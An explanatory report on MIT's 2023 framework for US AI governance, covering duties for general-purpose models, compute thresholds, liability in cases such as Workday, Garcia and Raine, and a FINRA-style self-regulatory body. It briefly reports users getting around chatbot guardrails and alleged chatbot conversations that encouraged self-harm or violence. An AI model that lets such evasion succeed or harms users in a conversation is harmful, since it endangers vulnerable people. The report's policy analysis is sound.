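# General-purpose AI, liability and self-regulation in MIT's 2023 framework for US AI governance

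## The framework and its rules for general-purpose AI

*A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston, 2023), a short proposal published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in November 2023, recommends extending existing law to artificial intelligence (AI) as far as possible and adding new rules where existing law does not cover it. This is fairly easy to picture for a tool with one job, such as a program that sorts job applications, but much harder for general-purpose AI, systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that their makers offer for a wide range of uses.

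Dan Huttenlocher is dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, Asu Ozdaglar is its deputy dean, and David Goldston directs the MIT Washington Office. An ad hoc committee of thirteen academics, mostly economists and computer scientists, advised them. Several members also wrote companion briefs on narrower subjects, which are collected on MIT's *AI Policy Briefs* page. The authors were writing for US policymakers. They wanted to keep the American lead in AI and to get AI deployed in ways that benefit people broadly.

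### The starting rule and where it strains

Huttenlocher and colleagues want laws that regulate a human activity to apply also when people do it with AI. The standard should stay the same wherever possible, and the agency that already oversees the field should enforce it. The rule would cover police departments and courts setting bail, as well as hospitals and banks. Huttenlocher and colleagues contrast this approach with that of the European Union, which was then writing AI law from scratch. They argue in part that society has already decided which human activities are risky enough to regulate, so a rule that follows the activity covers many high-risk uses of AI without a new list. Their precedent is the autonomous vehicle, which they describe as subject to the same standards as a car with a human driver. They admit that the rule is awkward to apply to some laws that depend on intent, because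 software has none, though the people who build or use it may.

The framework depends on knowing which field an AI system belongs to. It would therefore legally require providers, the companies that develop AI systems and supply them to others, to state a system's intended purpose before deployment. It leaves open how detailed the statement must be. Agencies could write rules, or courts could decide case by case what counts as adequate. Relying on the courts would be vaguer but more flexible, and according to the paper it works only if buyers can make effective demands on providers and enforce the contracts they negotiate.

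A system's stated purpose is supposed to determine which regulator oversees it. A résumé filter's purpose brings it under discrimination law, for example, but GPT-4 has no comparable purpose to state. Huttenlocher and colleagues concede that its provider "cannot be expected to disclose all the intended uses". Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Large Language Models*, the companion brief on the kind of model behind ChatGPT, say that specifying those uses is difficult and perhaps impossible. This way of choosing a regulator therefore fails for some of the most widely available systems.

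The framework proposes asking providers about particular uses instead of all of them. The government could require a provider to disclose whether certain uses, such as dispensing medical advice, are intended. It could also require guardrails, which are technical measures that prevent improper uses, and regulation could specify which uses to block. Providers might have to monitor how people use a system after release, as drug companies often must with medicines. The government could specify which problems providers have to uncover, report and address, and it could require a pilot before wide release. The framework presents these measures as options, not as draft legislation. It states more firmly that a general system would have to comply with the laws that govern the same activity by humans, whatever its provider declares.

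### Medical advice from a general chatbot

Suppose someone describes a week of chest tightness to a general chatbot, lists their medicines, and asks whether to see a doctor.

The framework starts with existing law. For example, the United States has strict medical licensing laws, and MIT says in its announcement of the briefs that an AI system that diagnoses or prescribes while posing as a doctor should break the law as clearly as a human impostor does. The ordinary case, in which a chatbot answers medical questions without claiming to be a doctor, is less clear. Kim and colleagues point out that people tend to take fluent text as authoritative, and that users may lack the expertise to judge answers about health. The Food and Drug Administration would keep its authority over AI that aids diagnosis, but it is unclear whether a chatbot sold for general use counts as such a product.

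Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, customers may not build or offer tools that give others tailored advice that requires a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also may not imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials, and they may not automate high-stakes medical actions without human review. The 2025 wording was broader because it barred giving licensed advice itself, with medical advice as a named example. On its face, the current ban applies to companies that build on the model, not to a person asking about their own chest.

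OpenAI announced a dedicated health service in January 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), and began opening it to US adults in July. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that ChatGPT can help them understand the information and track changes. But a company spokesman said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of care, diagnosis or treatment. He was responding to a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, among other things, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026).

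If a regulator asked OpenAI the framework's question of whether dispensing medical advice is an intended use, the company would presumably say no, even though it offers a product that compares a patient's lab results with earlier ones. The regulator would learn little from a yes-or-no declaration and would need to ask about narrower uses, such as reading a test result, suggesting a dose or telling someone that a symptom can wait.

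Other leading providers use similar disclaimers, at least for legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as using them to shift liability away from themselves. A declaration that serves mainly to shift blame does little to serve the framework's purpose of telling regulators and buyers what a system is for.

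Declaring a use unintended also does nothing to prevent it. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, its alert on the 2025 wording, that the tools would keep working the same way and that users could still ask for medical advice. Huttenlocher and colleagues pair the declaration with guardrails against unintended uses and reject pages of small print as a form of warning, so a provider could not rely on a usage policy alone. A guardrail for the chest-pain question might refuse to adjust a dose, or interrupt the conversation to recommend emergency care. But Kim and colleagues noted in 2023 that users can get around guardrails by manipulating what they type, and that nobody could give strict guarantees against unpredictable behavior.

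Monitoring is more promising in theory. A company that hosts a chatbot could sample health conversations and count how often the answers played down an emergency. But harm from a chatbot is harder to detect than harm from a medicine. A patient who reacts badly to a pill will often see a doctor who can connect the two, while someone who stayed home on a chatbot's advice may never tell the company, and the conversation log won't show what happened next. Reporting duties could partly solve this if the government named the events that matter, such as a wrong dose or a missed emergency, and required providers to look for and report them.

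OpenAI voluntarily came close to the last remedy, the pilot, when it took feedback from early testers and waited about six months between announcement and general launch. But it was piloting only a feature, and ChatGPT had already been answering health questions. Huttenlocher and colleagues mean pilots of new general-purpose systems, and they do not explain what such a pilot should measure when the system has no fixed task.

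### What the language-model brief adds

Monitoring and most guardrails depend on the provider running the model on its own computers. Kim and colleagues also account for models run elsewhere. They sort language models by how general they are and by whether the developer keeps them in-house, hosts them for outside users through a website or programming interface, or offers them for download. They assign each combination its own set of duties.

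| | In-house | Hosted | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose model** | Disclosure | Monitoring and disclosure of use cases; guardrails against misuse; auditing | Risk assessment before deployment; documentation of training data and evaluation; disclosure of inappropriate uses and risks |
| **Specialized tool** | Compliance with the rules of its field; support for outside audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | The same, plus guardrails against misuse | Compliance with the rules of its field; risk assessment before deployment; documentation of training data and intended uses |

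The columns are based on three considerations: how much outsiders can see, how much control the developer keeps over use, and whether the developer can still fix the model later. If OpenAI hosts the medical chatbot, it can monitor the chatbot's use and change the model quickly. But when a developer posts a similar model for download, anyone can run it themselves and remove most of its guardrails with a little retraining. The developer has trouble monitoring or correcting those copies, so the duties shift to assessment and paperwork before release.

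The scheme is not quite consistent about risk assessments. In their summary, Kim and colleagues call for one before release, whatever the release method, but their table lists one only for downloadable models. The summary's rule makes more sense, since a hosted chatbot can reach a very large number of people on its first day.

In the main brief, Huttenlocher and colleagues say the government "could" require guardrails, but Kim and colleagues say regulation "should" require hosted models to have guardrails against reasonably predictable misuse. Kim and colleagues also propose two duties that are not in the main brief. Developers would notify regulators when they release a general model, so that officials can learn about the market and build capacity before they have detailed rules to enforce. Companies that use models in regulated fields would store copies of the weights, the numbers that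 make up a trained model, for a set period. An investigator could then examine the system that rejected a job applicant, even if the company had since replaced it.

Kim and colleagues suggest letting imperfect models onto the market with warnings while announcing stricter standards years ahead. For example, a chatbot could have to tell users about its weaknesses now and back each factual claim with a source some years later. Kim and colleagues draw on car regulation, where a 2007 statute raised fuel-economy standards in steps and the highway safety agency announced its backup-camera mandate four years before it took effect. They would also reward providers who voluntarily adopt safety techniques, for instance with lighter oversight or reduced liability.

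### Defining AI by function or by training compute

Any such duty requires a definition of AI. Huttenlocher and colleagues would define AI by what it does, as "any technology for making decisions or recommendations, or for generating content". They advise against technical terms such as "foundation model", a large trained model on which other products are built, because such terms are hard to define and likely to change or go out of date.

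Read literally, the framework's functional definition covers a camera and a spreadsheet that recommends when to reorder paper. This breadth does little harm under the starting rule, because the obligations come from the activity, and an employer who screens applicants with a spreadsheet is already subject to discrimination law. It becomes a problem for duties that apply to general-purpose AI as such, like pilots and monitoring, because the definition gives no way to distinguish GPT-4 from a spreadsheet that needs no pilot. The framework adds only that the meaning of "general-purpose AI" will change and that regulation should be flexible enough to follow.

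California's law on frontier models, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A bill analysis for the California Legislature presents the threshold as a way to reach only well-resourced companies at the frontier, those spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A developer can check in advance whether it is covered, which is impossible under a definition like "any technology for making decisions".

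The threshold was soon outdated. On December 4, 2026, a little over fourteen months after SB 53 became law, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. These totals include the later stages of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out, so omitting those stages does not explain the low figures. Some of the year's other Claude models may have exceeded the threshold, so Anthropic may well remain a covered developer even though several of its strong models fall outside the definition.

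Anthropic concluded that the threshold is too high and too narrow. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said a rule based only on 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, a change it expects to affect it more than most of its competitors. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

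Other technical measures have the same problem. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers refine it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference in scores came from later stages of training. The exact gaps mean little because the test setups differed, but a regulator tracking only loss would have seen almost no change between the models.

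This supports the 2023 brief's warning about technical definitions, but regulators still can't use the functional definition to decide whom to ask for a safety plan before something goes wrong. Even Anthropic, which considers compute a poor guide to capability, backs a compute threshold, though a lower one. The California Legislature also anticipated part of the problem, writing in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

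### Whether general-purpose AI is the right target

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think it is a mistake to aim rules at general-purpose AI at all. They call it a "poor regulatory target" and write that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". One model can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. The risks are unsuitable material in the stories, invented citations or leaked client secrets in the contracts, and security holes in the code. A rule that covers all three has to leave out the details that make each one risky. It has to rely on what the uses have in common, usually technical properties such as model size or compute, which are poor indicators of any particular harm.

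Wang and colleagues' second objection applies directly to the pilot. A tester can check a résumé filter against known outcomes within a bounded set of inputs, and another tester can repeat the check. A general model has no single task to check, so testers use benchmarks of broad abilities instead, which are often only loosely related to real work. A customer who later adapts the model can change its behavior again. Wang and colleagues would regulate applications and their consequences. They accept technical thresholds only as a last resort, when rules aimed at the activity are demonstrably impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They cite European law on genetically modified crops as a warning. It targeted one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also alter a plant's genes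 and may be no safer.

The framework shares much of this position, since Huttenlocher and colleagues also begin with the activity and distrust technical definitions. The main disagreement is over the duties of the general model's provider, and the framework has a decent reply. A rule requiring a guardrail on any chatbot not meant to give medical advice still regulates a use, although it applies to the company that controls the model. Often no other company can comply. When someone asks ChatGPT a health question, no clinic or app developer stands between them and OpenAI, so regulating the application means regulating the provider. Ozdaglar made a related point at the launch, saying that foundation models "should not be completely left out of consideration" when others build on them. Wang and colleagues grant that upstream providers keep control over the systems they release and should not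 escape responsibility for harm downstream.

The reply works less well for pilots, where the objection about testing stands, and for uses that no regulator has named. A duty to disclose "certain uses" requires someone to list them. Medical advice was easy to list in 2023 because medicine already had licenses and an agency. For a use with no human counterpart in existing law, the starting rule provides no standard or enforcer, and the framework's fallback is a possible new federal agency.

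## Who is responsible when a product built on a general model does harm

Many people encounter a general model only through a product that another company built on it. When such a product does harm, several companies could be at fault. Huttenlocher and colleagues call this kind of product an AI stack, by analogy with ordinary software, where programs use one another through interfaces. Their example is a hiring system that runs on GPT-4.

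MIT's 2023 framework places responsibility first on the provider and the user of the finished product. For a hiring system, these are the company that sells it and the employer that runs it. The provider of a component, such as the general model, may share responsibility if the component did not perform as promised. Builders should therefore ask the model's provider how the model would handle their intended function, and seek enforceable guarantees that it will perform as stated. Because components can interact in unexpected ways, auditors should test the whole stack. Courts could also be more severe with a company if its system failed to perform as claimed and nobody had run an appropriate audit.

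The practical case for this order is that the vendor chose the task and the employer chose the vendor, while the model's provider may know nothing about either choice. An applicant is also more likely to be able to identify the employer than the model behind the vendor's product. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that a company that uses a general model in a regulated field with minimal changes should answer for whether the use is responsible and legal. They leave future law to decide how much that company can recover from the model's provider.

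Responsibility is harder to assign when a product uses open-source components, because a developer that posts a model for free typically promises nothing about it. Huttenlocher and colleagues would hold the company that builds a service on an open model responsible for how the model behaves. The developer would still have to state intended uses and follow best practice on guardrails, as a commercial provider would. Kim and colleagues would add liability for developers that distribute models others use to cause foreseeable harm. The company and the developer could then both be responsible for the same failure, and neither brief explains how to divide liability between them. It is also unclear how much credit a developer should get for guardrails it knows others can remove.

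### The fork in the toaster

Sometimes the user is to blame. Huttenlocher and colleagues compare this to putting a fork in a toaster, which is the user's fault only because most people know what toasters are and what electricity does. They want liability law to make clear which uses of AI are likewise the user's fault. This requires declared purposes and guardrails, as well as a public that understands roughly what AI can and can't do. What a reasonable user should know will change over time.

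In most cases the provider would be responsible unless it could show that the user should have known the use was irresponsible and that the use "could not have been foreseen or prevented by the provider".

That phrase has two readings. The stricter one requires the provider to prove that it could neither foresee nor prevent the use, so a company that foresaw a misuse and did everything possible to stop it would still be liable. The looser one requires proof of only one of the two. The wording favors the stricter reading. But Huttenlocher and colleagues also suggest more severe liability for general-purpose providers that could reasonably have foreseen a use and neither blocked it with guardrails nor gave warnings that a user was likely to see and heed. This implies that good guardrails and warnings should reduce a provider's liability, which fits the looser reading better. Kim and colleagues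 would likewise make the developer of a hosted model liable for leaving out the guardrails they call for.

### A hiring tool with four parties

Suppose a vendor builds a résumé-screening tool on a hosted general model and sells it to a hospital chain. A 55-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job and is rejected within the hour. The model turns out to give lower scores to people whose graduation dates reveal their age.

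If the vendor never asked the model's provider how the model treats age, the hospital chain and the vendor pay. The provider broke no promise, because it made none about hiring. The framework doesn't specify how to divide liability between vendor and employer, so that depends on discrimination law and their contract. The provider could still be liable, because the proposal for more severe liability covers foreseeable uses that a provider neither blocked nor warned about, and sorting résumés is a very foreseeable use of a language model. Huttenlocher and colleagues don't say which rule applies when a provider has broken no promise but has also taken no precautions.

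Now suppose the provider had guaranteed that changing the graduation year on an otherwise identical résumé would move the score by no more than one point, but the score moves by ten. The bookkeeper can still claim against the hospital chain and the vendor, but the vendor can now recover at least part of the money from the provider. The hospital chain has no contract with the provider, so it can recover money only through the vendor, and a small vendor may go bankrupt first.

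Such a guarantee would be hard to write. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in input can produce meaningfully different responses, so the provider could realistically promise only an average or a failure rate for a named version of the model. The vendor also might not discover a breach before launch, because the candidates in a test may differ from the people who apply, as Huttenlocher and colleagues point out.

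In a third version, the vendor sold the tool to rank candidates for a recruiter to review, but the hospital chain automatically rejected everyone below a cutoff. If the vendor had stated the limit plainly, the hospital chain should have known not to use the tool this way. But the vendor could easily have foreseen this use and could have prevented it by withholding scores until a recruiter opened the application. Under the toaster test, the vendor would therefore pay along with its customer. The hospital chain would bear the whole cost only if it had done something the vendor could not anticipate or block. The model's provider would probably pay nothing, unless the biased scores also broke a promise it had made.

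### Workday as the employer's agent

A case about hiring software has been before a federal court in San Francisco since 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using Workday's screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that the discrimination statutes do not cover a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent when its customers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program carries out that function. She contrasted Workday with the maker of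 a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out applicants over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

Lin also gave Workday's lawyers a hypothetical in which a vendor knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers who buy it do not. She concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

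The ruling fits the framework's first rule, under which the vendor and employer are both responsible, but it leaves the position of a general model's provider uncertain. A model that scores a résumé takes part in the decision in a way that a spreadsheet does not, but the employer delegated the job to the vendor and may not know which model the vendor uses. The gap in Lin's hypothetical could recur if the model's provider knew of a bias and neither the vendor nor the employer did.

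Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed because they concern a practice's unequal effects and do not require intent. The ruling supports the framework's concern about laws that depend on intent, which are much harder to apply to software than rules about effects.

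The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. It conditionally certified a nationwide age-discrimination collective, a group suit that people must opt into, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Judge Lin largely denied another motion to dismiss in 2026, according to Fellows's *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (2026). The employers' association ASE notes that one surviving claim treats employment gaps as a proxy for disability.

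More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of November 10, 2026, in which Workday tries to stop applicants from suing as a group. Workday argues that a court could judge agency only job by job, because each customer switches on and configures the features and recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

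These are one side's arguments, but they raise a practical problem for shared responsibility. An applicant has to show that the software evaluated them before anyone can ask which company's component failed. Kim and colleagues' proposal to store old model weights would not help, because the weights would not show whether the employer ran the model on that application. Employers would also have to record which applications they ran it on.

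### Google as a component maker

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether the company behind the underlying model can be held responsible. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI chatbot app. The app's founders had earlier developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

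The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) allowed the claim against Google to proceed. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and had supplied computing services the app needed to run. The court added that she would have had no component claim if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

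Neither kind of liability requires a broken promise, which is the main difference from the framework. Under the framework, a component's provider shares responsibility when the component falls short of what the provider promised. Under either kind of liability, a model provider that had disclaimed everything in its contract with the app's maker could still face a claim from the injured family.

The ruling would not make every model provider liable, however. The court cited an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but still had not substantially participated in integrating them. A provider that sells the same model access to thousands of customers has probably participated even less. A plaintiff would then have to prove that the model itself was defective.

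Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The court found her allegations sufficient, partly because Google employees had researched the dangers of its models and internal reports had described LaMDA's defects. The framework would have companies look for problems in their models, but a company that records a problem it finds also produces evidence against itself, which gives it an incentive not to look or not to keep records.

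A Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google did not create any component part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Google, Character Technologies and its two founders agreed to settle, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The component ruling is therefore one trial court's view of what a plaintiff may plead. It would do little for the rejected bookkeeper, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage.

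### A chatbot with no company in between

*Raine v. OpenAI* involves no separate vendor that could share the blame. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which he first used for homework. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide.

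OpenAI's defense comes close to a fork-in-the-toaster argument. The technology news site TechSpot reports that the company attributes the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and points out that its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also claims he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters.

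Under the framework's test, OpenAI would have trouble showing that Raine's use was "unforeseeable". A company that writes a rule against a use has foreseen it, and the alleged flags would suggest it could see this particular case developing. OpenAI would also have to show that a distressed 16-year-old should have known better, and Huttenlocher and colleagues consider small print such as terms of service an inadequate warning. Its better argument is that it tried to prevent the harm and Raine got around the safeguards. That helps only on the looser reading of the test, and only if OpenAI could not reasonably have done more, for example by ending the conversations or alerting someone.

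In February 2026, a California court ordered twelve such cases against OpenAI to proceed together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Raine* is one of them. The order determines where the cases will be heard but not whether OpenAI is liable.

Another suit shows that liability depends heavily on what a provider has to foresee. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Nobody at OpenAI may have foreseen this man's plan, but the company could certainly foresee that some users would discuss violence. The framework refers to foreseeing "a use", which suggests the test is whether a provider could foresee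 the general kind of use. If courts adopted that test, providers could rarely argue that a use was unforeseeable, and most disputes would be about whether their safeguards were good enough.

### What a guarantee is worth

The framework's rule for components depends on promises, and Huttenlocher and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the law lets builders demand guarantees and enforce them. They write that in 2023, those who built on general models knew too little about the components and had little recourse if something went wrong. Kim and colleagues write that developers of general models make "few or no promises".

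The published terms give builders little to rely on. In *Raine*, OpenAI cites a clause in which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of factual information. Standard contracts for hosted software commonly disclaim warranties and cap damages, often at roughly what the customer has paid. If the vendor in the hiring example spends $20,000 a year on model access and faces a $5 million discrimination judgment, a guarantee capped this way would cover very little of it. A large bank might negotiate better terms, but a startup with ten employees probably has to accept the standard ones.

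Providers sometimes offer guarantees without negotiating with each customer. Huttenlocher and colleagues mention Microsoft's promise to defend paying customers of its generative AI products against copyright claims and to cover any judgment or settlement, if the customer used the built-in guardrails and filters. The framework recommends something similar, including the condition that the user behave responsibly. But copyright risk is easier for a provider to take on, because much of it comes from the provider's own training data and is similar for every customer, whereas the risk of discrimination depends heavily on each employer's applicants and settings.

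Bargaining is more realistic between employers and vendors. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025), the employment law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to require contractual assurances from AI vendors. But if the vendor can't get a matching promise from the model's provider, these assurances only move the loss from the employer to the vendor.

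Lawmakers can avoid the problem by making component makers liable regardless of their contracts. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, does this and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the injured person can recover the full amount from either maker without proving fault, and neither maker can exclude that liability by contract. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, much as Huttenlocher and colleagues propose. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would also treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers.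 The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

Rules of this kind suit cases like *Garcia* better than the hiring example. The European directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. The bookkeeper would still have to rely on discrimination law, and the vendor on whatever the model's provider had promised.

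## A self-regulatory organization on the model of FINRA

Some AI falls outside every existing agency's field. Huttenlocher and colleagues would first address it through audits, in a system like the one for company accounts. They think the federal government "may need to establish a new agency" only for what audits can't handle. They want the agency's scope to be as narrow as possible, because a single agency for all of AI's many applications would be hard to create. The agency could hire strong technical staff, who could also advise existing regulators. An existing agency could take the job instead, but it would need a regulatory mission, enough prestige to recruit good people, and no controversies that might complicate its oversight of AI.

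Huttenlocher and colleagues discuss in one sentence a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Their example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A similar body for AI "might undertake much of the detailed work under federal oversight", developing standards and overseeing how companies apply them.

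Huttenlocher was more definite in MIT's launch announcement, where he said a government considering new agencies "should really look at this SRO structure" because AI is complex and its regulator has to be responsive. A specialized body could build up knowledge of the field and adjust as the industry changed. In response to concerns about companies regulating themselves, he said the government would still charter and oversee the body.

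The brief omits most of the details that would determine how strong such a body would be. Huttenlocher and colleagues don't say which companies would have to join, who would fund it, how it could punish a company that broke its rules, or where that company could appeal.

### Standards for AI auditors

Huttenlocher and colleagues separately suggest a body that would set standards for audits. They want these standards to be public because whoever designs an audit can easily make it hide a real problem or suggest one that doesn't exist. The standards could come from a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, or from a federal body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They would specify what an audit should find out, such as whether a system's results are biased, and what data the auditor should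 use. Audits of systems already in use would also need confidentiality rules, because the auditor may have to see an organization's private records.

Writing audit standards is a smaller job than FINRA's. For the résumé-screening tool in the hiring example, a standard might require the auditor to change the graduation year on a thousand résumés and report how far the scores moved, but it would not set a limit on that movement. An SRO could set the limit and fine a vendor that exceeded it, although in hiring the framework leaves such decisions to the agencies that already enforce discrimination law.

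### How FINRA works

FINRA's power starts with compulsory membership. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a public company can choose which stock exchange to list on, but a brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities. There seem to be some exceptions, since Smith (2026), FINRA's head of complex investigations, told a House subcommittee that "most" US broker-dealers are members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

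The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's board to be independent of the industry. The board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with an industry member.

Suppose FINRA wants to change how brokers record customer complaints. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A substantial rewrite must first go through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

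FINRA examines its members to see whether they follow the rules. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A firm that disputes the decision can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Thomas thinks the same arrangement would suit AI, partly because a private body can pay market salaries and update its tests quickly. Compulsory membership would also keep a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. In his later article, Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedoms. But he puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. This is a more concrete version of Huttenlocher's argument for responsiveness. It is fairly convincing on pay, but how fast an SRO can act depends more on its supervisor.

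### From 1934 to 1975

The SEC used to supervise less closely. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. The Maloney Act extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and eventually led to the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor.

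Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 because self-regulation had fallen short so often, according to a history of the model that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published in August 2026. The change made more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change those rules, write its own and enforce federal law directly.

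The FINRA that Huttenlocher and colleagues cite therefore came out of the stricter system. An AI body as free as exchanges were in 1934 could move faster, but it would have little of the oversight that Huttenlocher offered as reassurance.

### The proposals of 2026

In an April 2026 article, Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed an SRO for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. His later recap of the idea's progress begins with that article, although MIT had suggested an SRO more than two years earlier. His SRO would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

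Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set danger level on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or keep the model off the market. If it released the model without finishing the process, the SRO could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law.

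In June, Google proposed a similar body in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article. The industry would fund this "frontier AI regulatory organization", and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. At first, though, the developer in Thomas's example would mostly be held to its own standards. It would publish a safety framework, attest before each major release that it had followed that framework, and hire an auditor to check once a year. The new body would receive the audit reports in confidence. Audits of the models themselves against common standards would come later. For less capable AI, Google wants existing law to apply, much as Huttenlocher and colleagues do.

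Other leading companies based their proposals on different models. OpenAI's June plan relied on strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested copying the way the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation, according to SiliconANGLE.

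Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. Developers would voluntarily share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, so the developer in Thomas's example could ignore a bad result at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

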